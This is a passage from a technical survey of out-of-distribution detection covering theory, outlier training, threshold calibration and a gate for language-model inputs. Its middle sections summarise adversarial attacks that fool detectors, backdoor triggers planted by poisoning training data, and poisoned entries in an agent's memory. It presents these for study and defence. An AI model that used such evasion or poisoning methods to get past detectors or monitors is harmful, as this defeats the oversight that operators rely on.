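Unlike a single density, the ratio also does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Changing from waiting times to rates, for example, multiplies both densities at a point by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio.

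But computing the ratio requires p_out, which cannot be estimated from ID data alone. Every detector without OOD examples must therefore assume a p_out, explicitly or implicitly. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that ranking by ID density is equivalent to using an ideal classifier trained to separate ID data from uniform noise. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, therefore regard the likelihood ratio as the principled score rather than a correction to density. In their view, methods based on the ratio differ mainly in how they construct the data set that represents p_out.

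Järve and colleagues' defence of density has the same problem. The representation that makes the OOD data uniform depends on p_out, so finding it requires information about p_out that a detector lacks if it has seen only in-distribution data.

The assumption can also be about which level of detail matters. Li, Lu and colleagues imagine ID data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, and a model that captures the breeds scores every dog as more OOD than every cat. But only the two broad categories matter to someone who wants to detect other animals.

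Still, density is a reasonable choice for someone who knows nothing about the OOD inputs. If they came equally from N(2, 1) and N(−2, 1), ranking by ID density would be optimal. It would score 85.5% on each half, while ranking by x would score 92.1% on one half and 7.9% on the other, or 50% overall.

### What learning theory proves

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend their 2022 results on when ID data are enough. They fix a family of detectors and a collection of pairs of ID and OOD distributions. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm, given enough ID examples from any pair in the collection, comes arbitrarily close to the performance of the best detector in the family for that pair.

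If the collection contains every possible pair of in-distribution and OOD distributions, detection is not learnable for any nontrivial family of detectors. For example, a sample from N(0, 1) looks the same whether the OOD data follow N(2, 1) or N(−2, 1), but the best detectors for the two cases rank inputs in opposite orders.

Even when ID and OOD inputs do not overlap, detection remains unlearnable for typical model families with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Ordinary neural networks of a fixed size are one such family. For fully connected networks, detection can be learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are about 10^7398 possible CIFAR-sized images, and the family would have to include almost every possible way of dividing them into ID and OOD.

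The positive results need stronger assumptions. For example, detection is learnable if the family contains a perfect detector and the combined density of ID and OOD inputs is neither very high nor very low anywhere in a bounded region. Any sizeable part of that region without ID examples must then be OOD. With a suitable family, detection is also learnable if every ID input is at least some fixed distance from every OOD input, as may happen with far-OOD data. Fang and colleagues note that k-NN detection approaches the best result in that case. They leave near-OOD detection open, since near-OOD inputs may overlap with ID inputs.

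Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found these results too pessimistic and relaxed the definition of learnability. Fang and colleagues require one sample size that works for every pair, whereas Garov and Chaudhuri also consider algorithms that always finish but may need more data for some distributions than for others.

| Assumption about the inputs | Learnable if the sample size may vary? | Learnable with one sample size for all? |
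|---|---|---|
| ID and OOD do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than τ separates them | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has limited width |
| No overlap, and one of the two has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has limited width |
| No overlap, and the ID data have a density on a convex region | Yes | No |

The result in the first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The proof for the second row uses a cautious rule that accepts an input only if no pair consistent with the sample would make it OOD. With a gap of τ, the rule accepts everything within τ of a stored example, which is k-NN detection with k = 1.

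The guarantee can require an impossible amount of data. If ID embeddings are spread evenly through a 512-dimensional ball of radius 2τ, each stored example covers at most 1/2⁵¹² of its volume, so the rule needs at least about 10¹⁵⁴ examples. Real embeddings presumably vary in far fewer directions, which may be why retrieval works with thousands of examples.

A detector can still be useful when a problem is "not learnable". With the bell curves, density reaches 85.5% whether the OOD data lie to the left or to the right. That falls short of the 92.1% needed to meet the definition of learnable, but many operators would be glad to have such a detector.

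### What pretraining adds

Pretraining an encoder on millions of varied images can teach it features of dogs that a classifier trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks would not need. This is the most direct reply to the first step of the argument, and Li, Lu and colleagues agree that it helps. On ImageNet-OOD, maximum logit had an FPR95 of 84.6% with a ResNet-18 and 44.8% with the largest DINOv2 model. However, they found that models gain the information needed to separate ID from OOD images only slowly with scale. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, the linear classifier trained on both kinds of image had an error of over 5%.

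The best of six ordinary detectors performed worse than that linear classifier at every scale. The six did not include k-NN or unit-length Mahalanobis distance, so the remaining gap may be smaller than it appears.

The content of the pretraining data seems to matter more than the accuracy gained from pretraining. Among 54 models, AUROC rose with ImageNet accuracy up to about 75% accuracy and then varied widely. AUROC jumped for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which contains the classes of ImageNet-OOD.

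Good features do not specify what a detector should look for, though. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, all eight image–text models that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested had an FPR95 of at least 51%. When they gave one of them, SigLIP2-g, the true names of the foreign objects as negative labels, its FPR95 fell to 6.0%. The detector had good features but lacked the right names, as in the similar test by Xu and colleagues. Those names are information about p_out, so this result counters the first step of the argument but supports the third.

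Pretraining without labels can also fail to produce the features that detection needs. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves that detection must fail if an encoder keeps only what its unlabelled training task requires and that task is independent of the ID labels. For example, an encoder that learned only the backgrounds of portraits could not help detect an unfamiliar facial expression. Complete independence is probably rare with broad pretraining, but a narrow training task could come close.

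### Training on foreign examples

If the detector lacks p_out, one can try to supply examples of it, most simply by adding a class called "other". Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to classify keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network put bottles and cans in "other" because they resemble cups, but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

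Outlier exposure keeps the original classes and trains the classifier to be uncertain about a chosen set of OOD examples, called outliers. The training loss is

loss = classification loss on ID examples + α · cross-entropy between equal class probabilities and the prediction on outliers

where α sets the weight of the second term. With CIFAR-10 as ID, this improved detection on most OOD sets, but not on the handwritten digits of MNIST, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers.

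It also made the classifier less robust. Li, Lu and colleagues found that accuracy fell by more than ten points on images with a covariate shift, such as corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures and photographs of the same classes from other collections.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, found a similar drawback and a way to avoid it. They measured robustness by adding noise to the ID test images. All figures in the table are percentages, and DUL is their method.

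| ID set | Outliers | Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | Ordinary | 96.1 | 87.4 | 42.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small ImageNet images | Outlier exposure | 96.0 | 72.6 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small ImageNet images | DUL | 96.0 | 88.0 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | TIN-597 | Outlier exposure | 95.9 | 80.5 | 11.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | TIN-597 | DUL | 96.1 | 87.9 | 6.9 |
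| ImageNet-200 | The other 800 ImageNet classes | Outlier exposure | 84.9 | 74.8 | 53.6 |
| ImageNet-200 | The other 800 ImageNet classes | DUL | 85.7 | 75.6 | 49.1 |

The drop in performance depends on which outliers are used. It was 15 points with one set and 7 with the other, and it barely shows on clean test images. On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure caused almost no drop, but it also improved detection little over ordinary training, which had an FPR95 of 58.2%.

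Zhang, Feng and colleagues explain the trade-off with a theorem. If a network barely distinguishes noisy ID images from foreign ones, training it to be uncertain about the foreign ones also makes it uncertain about the noisy ones. The theorem gives a lower bound on the loss on noisy images. This bound rises as predictions on foreign images approach equal class probabilities, but it is too low to matter when the network easily distinguishes the two kinds of image.

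Some loss of confidence under covariate shift is desirable. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) notes that such shifts, which leave the set of labels unchanged, range from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible. A detector should flag the latter. But most of the noisy CIFAR-10 pictures are still recognisable, since the ordinary classifier labels 87% of them correctly.

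DUL (decoupled uncertainty learning) trains a network to flag outliers without relying on its class probabilities. The network outputs one positive number per class. The proportions of these numbers give the class probabilities, and their total indicates how much evidence there is. The outputs (50, 5, 5) and (10, 1, 1) both give the first class a probability of 83%, but the second has much less evidence behind it, with a total of 12 instead of 60. DUL fine-tunes a trained classifier to lower the total on outliers while keeping their class probabilities unchanged. Noisy ID images may then get lower totals but keep their correct labels.

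The results show that training on outliers need not make a classifier less robust. However, DUL still learns to recognize out-of-distribution inputs from the outliers chosen for training, and what it learns can be incomplete. Even with outliers from 800 classes, its FPR95 on ImageNet-200 is 49.1%.

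## Can someone fool the detector on purpose?

Most of the foreign inputs in the tests so far came from people who weren't trying to get past a detector. An attacker who can examine the model has much better odds, and often needs only changes to an image that nobody would notice. Such an attacker may want to do one of three things:

- make a foreign input look familiar, so that the system answers it
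- make a legitimate input look foreign, so that the system rejects it
- corrupt the training data or the reference bank, so that the detector misjudges later inputs

### Why a tiny change can move an embedding far

A colour image of 384 × 384 pixels contains 442,368 numbers. Suppose a score adds them up with weights of +1 or −1, and each number changes by 0.001, up or down. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.001 × √442,368, or 0.7. If every change has the same sign as its weight, nothing cancels and the score moves by 442. A neural network behaves much like a weighted sum for small changes to its input, so a chosen change can move its embeddings far even when random noise of the same size barely moves them.

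Every score computed from the embedding has this weakness. If an altered photograph of an aeroplane has the embedding of a typical cat, it also has a typical cat's Mahalanobis distance, k-NN distance and density.

The k-NN distance adds no weakness of its own, because moving an embedding changes the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour by at most the size of the move. Mahalanobis distance can magnify the move. For example, if the training embeddings have a standard deviation of 0.01 in some direction, moving an embedding 0.1 away from the mean in that direction adds 100 to its squared Mahalanobis distance.

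### How far the scores fall

Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers let an attack change each value by only a few steps on this scale. A limit of 8/255, for example, allows a change of up to 8 steps, or about 3% of the full range.

*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) assumed that the attacker knew the detector and could change each pixel by at most one intensity level (1/255). CIFAR-100 was the in-distribution dataset, and the attack made 128 CIFAR-10 images look in-distribution to a large ViT. The table gives AUROC (%).

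| Detector | No attack | Enlarged image altered (384 × 384) | Original image altered (32 × 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 94.3 | 27.5 | – |
| Mahalanobis | 98.0 | 41.3 | 93.1 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 97.1 | 71.8 | 90.1 |

The last column fits the explanation above, since the enlarged copies that the ViT receives have 144 times as many values to change as the original images. An operator may gain some protection by accepting only small images and enlarging them after they are submitted.

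Relative Mahalanobis distance resisted the attack best, perhaps because a change that moves an embedding closer to a class often moves it closer to the background Gaussian too. Its lead was smaller when the foreign images were house numbers: it fell to 43.2%, and plain Mahalanobis distance fell to 34.5%. The attack therefore worked at least as well on far-OOD images, which are normally easy to detect.

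Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, allowed pixel changes of up to 8/255 and also tested attacks on in-distribution images. The attacker again knew the detector. The table gives AUROC (%) for a ViT with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, averaged over eight OOD sets.

| Detector | No attack | OOD images altered | ID images altered | Both altered |
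|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 97.5 | 17.2 | 44.8 | 0.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 99.5 | 49.5 | 13.6 | 0.0 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 95.1 | 44.6 | 42.7 | 2.5 |

Softmax detection degrades most when an attacker tries to get out-of-distribution images accepted, while Mahalanobis distance degrades most when the attacker tries to get in-distribution images rejected. Geometry may explain the Mahalanobis result, since an out-of-distribution embedding has to land near a class mean to be accepted, whereas almost any large shift moves an in-distribution embedding away from one.

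Altering OOD images can make a detector's threshold useless. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) tested a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with maximum softmax probability as the detection score. At the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, the detector also accepted 92.6% of OOD images altered with a perturbation size of 2/255, and 99.99% at 8/255 (these rates are the FPR95).

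Retrieval-based detectors can be fooled too. Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, tested a detector of manufacturing defects that compares patches of an image with a bank of DINOv2 embeddings. With four reference images per product, an attacker who knew the detector reduced its AUROC from 97.5% to 25.8% by altering both normal and defective images by up to 8/255. The exact distance is awkward to attack because the nearest stored example can switch abruptly as an image changes, so the attack used a smooth approximation of it.

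### Attackers who ignore the detector

Mahalanobis distance looks much more resistant when an attack targets only the classifier. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) altered ID images to make a classifier mislabel them, then checked whether detectors flagged the altered images. The PGD attack pushes an image as far towards a wrong answer as a set limit allows (8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet-1K), while DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The table gives AUROC (%).

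| Detector | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, DeepFool | ImageNet-1K, PGD | ImageNet-1K, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 43.6 | 86.9 | 4.1 | 60.8 |
| k-NN distance | 69.2 | 85.8 | 55.7 | 58.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.5 | 79.6 | 99.95 | 49.2 |

The PGD attack makes the classifier very confident in the wrong label, so softmax confidence fails to flag the input. It probably also moves the embedding to an unusual place, where Mahalanobis distance can detect it. The DeepFool attack stops as soon as the label changes, and on ImageNet this means Mahalanobis distance detects it no better than chance.

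The near-perfect result against PGD also depends on the attacker not knowing about the detector. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tests the opposite kind of attack, which changes an image heavily while the classifier keeps its original label. It reports that Mahalanobis distance flagged 100% of such CIFAR-10 images when the attacker ignored it and 0% when the attacker took it into account. The attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

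However, trying to evade the detector can make it harder for an attacker to fool the classifier as well. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tests a score based on whether the classifier's decision survives small changes to the image. At 8/255, the score's AUROC was 73% against an attacker who ignored it and 5% against one who took it into account, but the second attacker could rarely fool the classifier and the detector together.

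### Image–text models and text

CLIP was the most fragile detector in Fort's study. When it was given names for both the ID and OOD classes, its AUROC fell from 94.7% to below 10% under a perturbation of 1/255. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) also describes models built on CLIP as highly vulnerable, and proposes pretraining CLIP on altered images from the start. However, *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that a version of CLIP trained to resist attacks did worse than ordinary CLIP in most tests with naturally difficult images.

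CLIP can also help detect attacks. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) compares images with selected text prompts. This comparison clearly separated clean from altered images for most kinds of attack, though DeepFool was again among the hardest to detect.

Attackers can't change a letter slightly, so they replace characters or whole words. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) reports attack success rates of 30% to 78% against widely used text classifiers, with synonym substitution working best. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes an attack that also replaces words, but targets the detectors that look for tampered text.

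Neither work attacks an OOD detector, so the size of the risk is less certain for text than for images. False rejections, at least, seem easy to cause. In the banking test by Li, Wang and colleagues, harmless rewording made Mahalanobis distance reject every legitimate question.

### Training on altered images

Adversarial training shows a model altered images while it learns, with the changes chosen to do the most harm. ALOE, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, proposed, combines this with outlier exposure:

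loss = worst classification loss near each ID example + λ · worst cross-entropy between equal class probabilities and the prediction near each outlier

"Near" means within the permitted change, and λ sets the weight of the outliers.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that earlier tests of such defences used changes that were too small or attacks that were too weak. Their method, ATD, trains a separate network to distinguish ID from OOD embeddings, using altered ID images, altered food photographs as outliers, and artificial OOD embeddings from a generator. The table shows their AUROC (%) on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

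| Training | No attack | OOD images altered | ID images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, no outliers (softmax score) | 73.5 | 44.2 | 46.2 | 17.4 |
| ALOE (softmax score) | 84.3 | 53.8 | 66.4 | 28.7 |
| ATD | 94.3 | 86.2 | 83.7 | 69.3 |

Outliers clearly help, but even ATD pays for its robustness on ordinary inputs. Without an attack, it ranks 5.7% of ID–OOD pairs wrongly, compared with 0.5% for the ViT with Mahalanobis distance. (The networks differ, so the training may not explain the whole gap.)

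Secrecy gives some protection as well. When the alterations came from attacks on other models, ATD's AUROC never fell below 86.5%.

Training a detector to resist small changes in colour doesn't protect it against other changes. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) found that three detectors trained to resist pixel-level attacks were vulnerable to affine changes, such as rotating or stretching a foreign image. An attacker may not need subtle changes to fool pixel density models, since these models already assign high likelihood to plain images.

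### Defences for a finished model

ROSS, the method of Stoica and colleagues, needs no retraining. It adds random noise to 25 copies of an image, scores each copy and takes the median. If the median is high enough to suggest an in-distribution image, ROSS raises the score, and raises it more when the 25 scores are close together.

The amount of noise determines how much detection performance is lost. The table gives AUROC (%) on CIFAR-10, with the standard deviation of the noise on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

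| Noise | No attack | OOD images altered, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2 | 18.9 |
| 0.05 | 89.6 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 84.7 | 54.3 |
| 0.25 | 58.8 | 50.5 |

No setting gets far above chance under this attack. At 2/255, the method is more useful, with 78.8% for a noise level of 0.1.

Khan and Krawczyk's defence shifts the image by a few pixels in several ways, takes the median distance for each patch, and uses a small network to move altered embeddings back towards clean ones. It raised AUROC under attack from 25.8% to 76.2% without harming detection on unaltered images. AUROC was 67.1% against an attacker who also knew the defence.

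### What a certificate guarantees

All these figures come from particular attacks, and a better attack could lower them. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) broke two published defences with stronger attacks in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*. A certificate avoids this problem by giving a mathematical bound that holds for every change to the input within a set limit.

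GOOD, the method of *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), bounds a classifier's confidence. For a foreign image z and a limit ε, it computes a number u(z) such that

max_k p(k | z′) ≤ u(z) for every image z′ with max_i |z′_i − z_i| ≤ ε

Here k runs over the classes and i over the colour values. To find u(z), the method passes ranges instead of single numbers through the network. For example, if one value lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, then twice the first minus the second lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Training lowers u(z) on a set of outliers.

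If the detector rejects images with a confidence below 0.6 and u(z) is 0.45, no permitted change can get z accepted. If u(z) is 0.7, the bound can't rule out acceptance. Each guarantee applies to a single image, so u(z) may still be high for foreign images unlike the training outliers. The guarantee also doesn't cover larger changes or attacks that get legitimate images rejected. GOOD was one of the three detectors that proved vulnerable to affine changes, which its guarantee excludes.

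The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so a useful bound constrains the whole network. Meinke and colleagues describe the earlier method as hard to train and say that it significantly limits accuracy. They instead certify a separate network that estimates q(x), the probability that x is ID, and combine it with an ordinary classifier for K classes:

p(k | x) = q(x) · p_classifier(k | x) + (1 − q(x)) / K

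The combined confidence can't exceed q(x) + (1 − q(x))/K, however confident the classifier is. With ten classes and a certificate that q stays below 0.2, the combined confidence stays below 0.28. Another change to the architecture prevents the overconfidence that ordinary networks develop on inputs extremely far from the training data.

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to certify detection for any architecture without extra training. The certificate covers changes up to a set straight-line (L2) distance between the original and altered images, rather than a set change to each value. Changing every value of a CIFAR image by 8/255 moves it a distance of 1.74, so a certificate with a smaller radius would not cover all attacks that change each value by up to 8/255.

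### Poisoned references and poisoned training

To make a foreign input look familiar to a k-NN detector, an attacker has to plant about k examples near it in the bank. Even with k = 1,000 on ImageNet, that is only 0.08% of the bank. A few planted examples have less effect on a Gaussian summary. If 1% of the examples lie ten standard deviations from the mean in one direction, they roughly double the variance in that direction, so the squared distance of a similar input falls from 100 to about 50.

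Shrinking the bank with farthest-point sampling can make poisoning worse, because the method tends to select unusual entries. *What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection* (2026) found that it puts substantially more contaminated image patches in the bank. However, the least contaminated bank did not give the best detection, so an operator can't judge a bank by its purity alone.

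A detector can also catch harmful entries planted in an AI agent's searchable memory, because they work only if they are similar to the questions that should retrieve them. *MEMSAD* (2026) flags a new entry if its similarity to recent questions is unusually high compared with that of trusted entries. A legitimate entry that is unusually relevant could also be flagged.

Poisoning the encoder's training data does more damage. In *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods*, Taghavi and Mirzaei (2024) assumed an attacker who could alter up to 10% of the training images. The attack trains the network to respond to faint patterns, called triggers, that make foreign images look familiar or legitimate ones look foreign. On street scenes without triggers, k-NN distance had an AUROC of 83.9%, so an ordinary test would not reveal the attack. With triggers on the test images, it fell to 2.5%. Softmax fell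 from 84.1% to 2.3%, and a density model of the embeddings from 80.2% to 5.1%. Seven existing defences raised the k-NN result to at most 16.0%. Rebuilding the bank from clean images would probably not help, because the encoder has learned the triggers.

A detector that looks for such triggers by comparing inputs with trusted examples needs those examples to be clean. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), the best variant's AUROC fell from 99.7% to 87.8% when 5% of the trusted set carried the same trigger as the attack. Trusted examples that carried a different trigger had no effect.

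### What a bank reveals about its members

A reference bank can also leak information about the people whose data it contains. Suppose a hospital's detector stores embeddings of patients' scans and reports the exact k-NN distance with k = 1. Anyone who has a copy of a scan can submit it, and a distance of zero strongly suggests that the scan is in the bank. With k = 50, the evidence is much weaker, because the stored copy only changes the score from the distance to the 50th other scan to the distance to the 49th.

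Class means and a shared covariance usually reveal less because they combine many scans, but this doesn't protect a class with only one example.

Someone who steals the bank and has the same encoder can check whether any number of scans are in it without contacting the hospital. Removing the patients' names doesn't prevent this, because the embeddings still identify matching images. The hospital should protect the bank as carefully as the scans, and return only "accept" or "reject" instead of the exact distance. If a patient asks the hospital to delete their data, it can easily remove the stored embedding, but an encoder trained on the scan may still retain information about it.

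## How should a threshold be set in a running service?

A running service uses a threshold to turn each score into a decision. How many of those decisions are wrong depends on the threshold and on how common OOD inputs are, so an operator can't determine it from AUROC alone. The operator can use held-out ID data to set a threshold that keeps false alarms (rejections of ID inputs) near a target rate, but can't use the same data to estimate how many OOD inputs will be accepted.

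### When most alarms are false

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 2% are OOD. Its detector has an FPR95 of 35%, and the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. The detector rejects 5% of the 9,800 ID requests, which gives 490 false alarms. It accepts 35% of the 200 OOD requests, so it misses 70 and catches 130. Of its 620 alarms, 130 (21%) are correct.

The table repeats the calculation for a service where 20% of requests are OOD.

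| | 2% OOD | 20% OOD |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 490 | 400 |
| OOD requests caught | 130 | 1,300 |
| OOD requests missed | 70 | 700 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 21% | 76% |
| Share of accepted requests that are OOD | 0.7% | 8.4% |

The detector has the same FPR95 in both columns, and the same AUROC, which *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes does not depend on how common each kind of input is. The share of alarms that are right does depend on it:

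πc / [πc + (1 − π)f]

Here π is the share of requests that are OOD, c is the share of OOD requests that the detector catches, and f is the share of ID requests that it rejects. When π is small, f matters most. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) gives an example from detecting AI-generated images. If 1% of images are synthetic, 57% of one detector's alarms are correct. An ensemble has a false-alarm rate 9.4 times as high, so only 13% of its alarms are correct.

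Accepting 95% of ID inputs is a convention for comparing detectors, and operators don't have to follow it. Suppose a lower threshold accepts 99% of ID inputs but reduces the share of OOD inputs caught from 65% to 45%. In 10,000 requests of which 2% are OOD, the lower threshold produces 392 fewer false alarms and misses 40 more OOD requests, which is worthwhile if a miss does less harm than about ten false alarms. If 20% are OOD, it produces 320 fewer false alarms and misses 400 more OOD requests, so a miss would have to do less harm than a single false alarm.

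### Ranking a new score among held-out ID scores

Conformal p-values turn any score into a rule with a known limit on false alarms. The operator sets aside n ID inputs that played no part in building the detector and computes their scores s₁ to s_n. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, define the p-value of a new input x with score s(x) as

p(x) = (1 + number of held-out scores at or below s(x)) / (n + 1)

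Suppose a service has nine held-out scores of 91, 88, 84, 79, 75, 70, 66, 58 and 41. A new input with a score of 60 has two of them below it, so its p-value is (2 + 1)/(9 + 1) = 3/10. An input with a score of 35 has none below it, so its p-value is 1/10, the lowest possible with nine scores. Rejecting inputs at p ≤ 0.05 therefore requires at least 19 held-out scores.

If the new input is ID, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties). The probability that p(x) ≤ α is therefore at most α, for any detector and any score distribution. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean that the input has a 3% chance of being ID. In the service where 2% of requests are OOD, 79% of the rejected requests are ID.

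The false-alarm guarantee holds on average over all the held-out sets the operator might have drawn. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) explain that the actual false-alarm rate for any one set follows a Beta distribution. With a target of 5%, the standard deviation of that rate is 2.2 percentage points for 99 held-out scores, 0.7 for 999 and 0.2 for 9,999.

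An operator who has only one held-out set can choose a stricter cut-off. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives a method for finding one that keeps the false-alarm rate below a limit α with a stated probability. With 999 scores, an α of 5% and a probability of 90%, the cut-off falls from 0.05 to 0.041.

A service can also limit the share of its alarms that are false by processing requests in batches. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values of a batch, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kq/m, and flags the inputs with the k smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that, on average, at most a share q of the flagged inputs are false alarms. The procedure needs many held-out scores. For example, to flag 100 of 10,000 requests with q = 20%, the 100th smallest p-value must be at most 0.002, which is impossible with fewer than 499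 held-out scores.

### What the guarantee does not cover

Setting a threshold on ID data to keep false alarms at 5% doesn't guarantee that the detector catches any particular share of OOD inputs. A detector that scores inputs at random would have the same false-alarm rate and catch only 5% of OOD inputs. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, note that thresholds set on ID data alone let through between 32% and 91% of OOD inputs in OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 tests.

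The limit on false alarms also depends on exchangeability, which means that the held-out inputs and the new ID input are equally likely in any order. Drift breaks this assumption. If a bank launches a travel card after collecting its held-out questions, questions about the card may score lower than the held-out ones, and the detector may reject far more than 5% of the card questions.

### False alarms by class and user group

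An overall false-alarm rate of 5% can hide a much higher rate for some inputs. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guarrera, Jin and colleagues, 2021) found that a single threshold produced very different false-alarm rates across classes. The overall rate therefore changes with the mix of classes. If the rate is 1% for one class and 9% for another, the overall rate is 5% when both classes are equally common, but 7.4% when four times as many inputs come from the second class. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each predicted class.

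In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) apply the same idea to objects that a vision model has marked with boxes. They compute each box's p-value only from ID boxes that are similar in size and match it in whether they touch the edge of the image. The limit on false alarms then holds within each group.

Their simplest example shows that a single threshold also harms detection. Half the boxes are small and half are large. The average distance is 10 for small ID boxes and 0 for large ones. OOD boxes of each size average 2 units farther out, and distances within each group have a standard deviation of 1. A single threshold that accepts 95% of ID boxes rejects about 10% of the small ones and none of the large ones, and it misses every large OOD box. Ranking each box within its own size group raises AUROC from 71% to 92%.

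An operator can also set separate thresholds for languages, branches or types of customer, if the service knows the group when the request arrives. But each group needs its own held-out inputs, and with 99 inputs the true false-alarm rate could easily be 3% or 7%. For smaller groups, it may be better to keep the common threshold and check the false alarms by hand.

### SCOPE: a calibrated gate on a language model

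SCOPE, the method of Li and colleagues, combines conformal calibration with a test for whether a whole stream of requests has changed. It leaves the language model frozen and works in three steps:

1. For each layer, fit a linear classifier that separates ID messages from example OOD messages, using the embedding of the last token. Keep the layer with the highest AUROC on further examples from the same OOD source.
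2. Set the rejection threshold from held-out ID messages, with a target of 5% false alarms.
3. Start with an evidence value of 1. Multiply it by 0.30/0.05 = 6 after each rejection and by 0.70/0.95 = 0.74 after each acceptance. Flag the stream if the value reaches 100.

If the gate rejects at most 5% of messages, the average factor in the third step is at most 1, so the probability that the value reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the operator monitors it. The 0.30 is a guess at how often the gate will reject messages after a change.

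Li and colleagues tested streams containing only new messages, in shuffled order. The table compares the linear gate with Mahalanobis distance, using the same layer and calibration for both. All figures are percentages.

| Known messages → new messages | Linear: AUROC | Linear: rejected | Linear: streams flagged | Mahalanobis: AUROC | Mahalanobis: rejected | Mahalanobis: streams flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
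| Film reviews → translation data | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Travel requests → banking requests | 98 | 94 | 100 | 99 | 92 | 100 |
| Newsgroup posts → sentence pairs (MNLI) | 75 | 40 | 85 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| 38 banking intents → 39 others | 45 | 4 | 1 | 70 | 18 | 76 |
| Film reviews → more of the same | 50 | 6 | 2 | 50 | 5 | 1 |

In the third row, Mahalanobis distance has the higher AUROC but rejects nothing. The sentence pairs score lower than most newsgroup posts but higher than the most unusual 5%, which determine the threshold.

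The linear gate learns from OOD examples, so its results depend on how well those examples represent what arrives later. In a separate comparison on Banking77, it reached an AUROC of 95.8%, against 45% in the table. The gap suggests that it had learned to recognise particular OOD intents. Mahalanobis distance rejected all of the harmlessly reworded banking questions, while the linear gate rejected only 13%. However, the gate also caught only 4% of new intents, so it was rejecting few inputs of any kind.

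Calibration also did not hit the target false-alarm rate exactly. Across five sets of in-distribution messages, the measured rate ranged from 1.1% to 8.6%, probably because some of the sets were small.

A real stream is harder to flag because it contains mostly ID requests. With factors of 6 and 0.74, the evidence grows in the long run only if the gate rejects more than about 15% of requests. The gate rejects 6.2% in the service with 2% OOD, so the evidence would shrink. With 20% OOD, it rejects 17%, and the evidence would reach 100 after roughly 90 requests. Betting on a rejection rate of 0.062 instead of 0.30 would flag the service with 2% OOD after about 3,300 requests. But an unlucky set of 999 held-out scores could produce a 6.2% rejection rate without any OOD inputs.

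### Choosing a detector and measuring its misses

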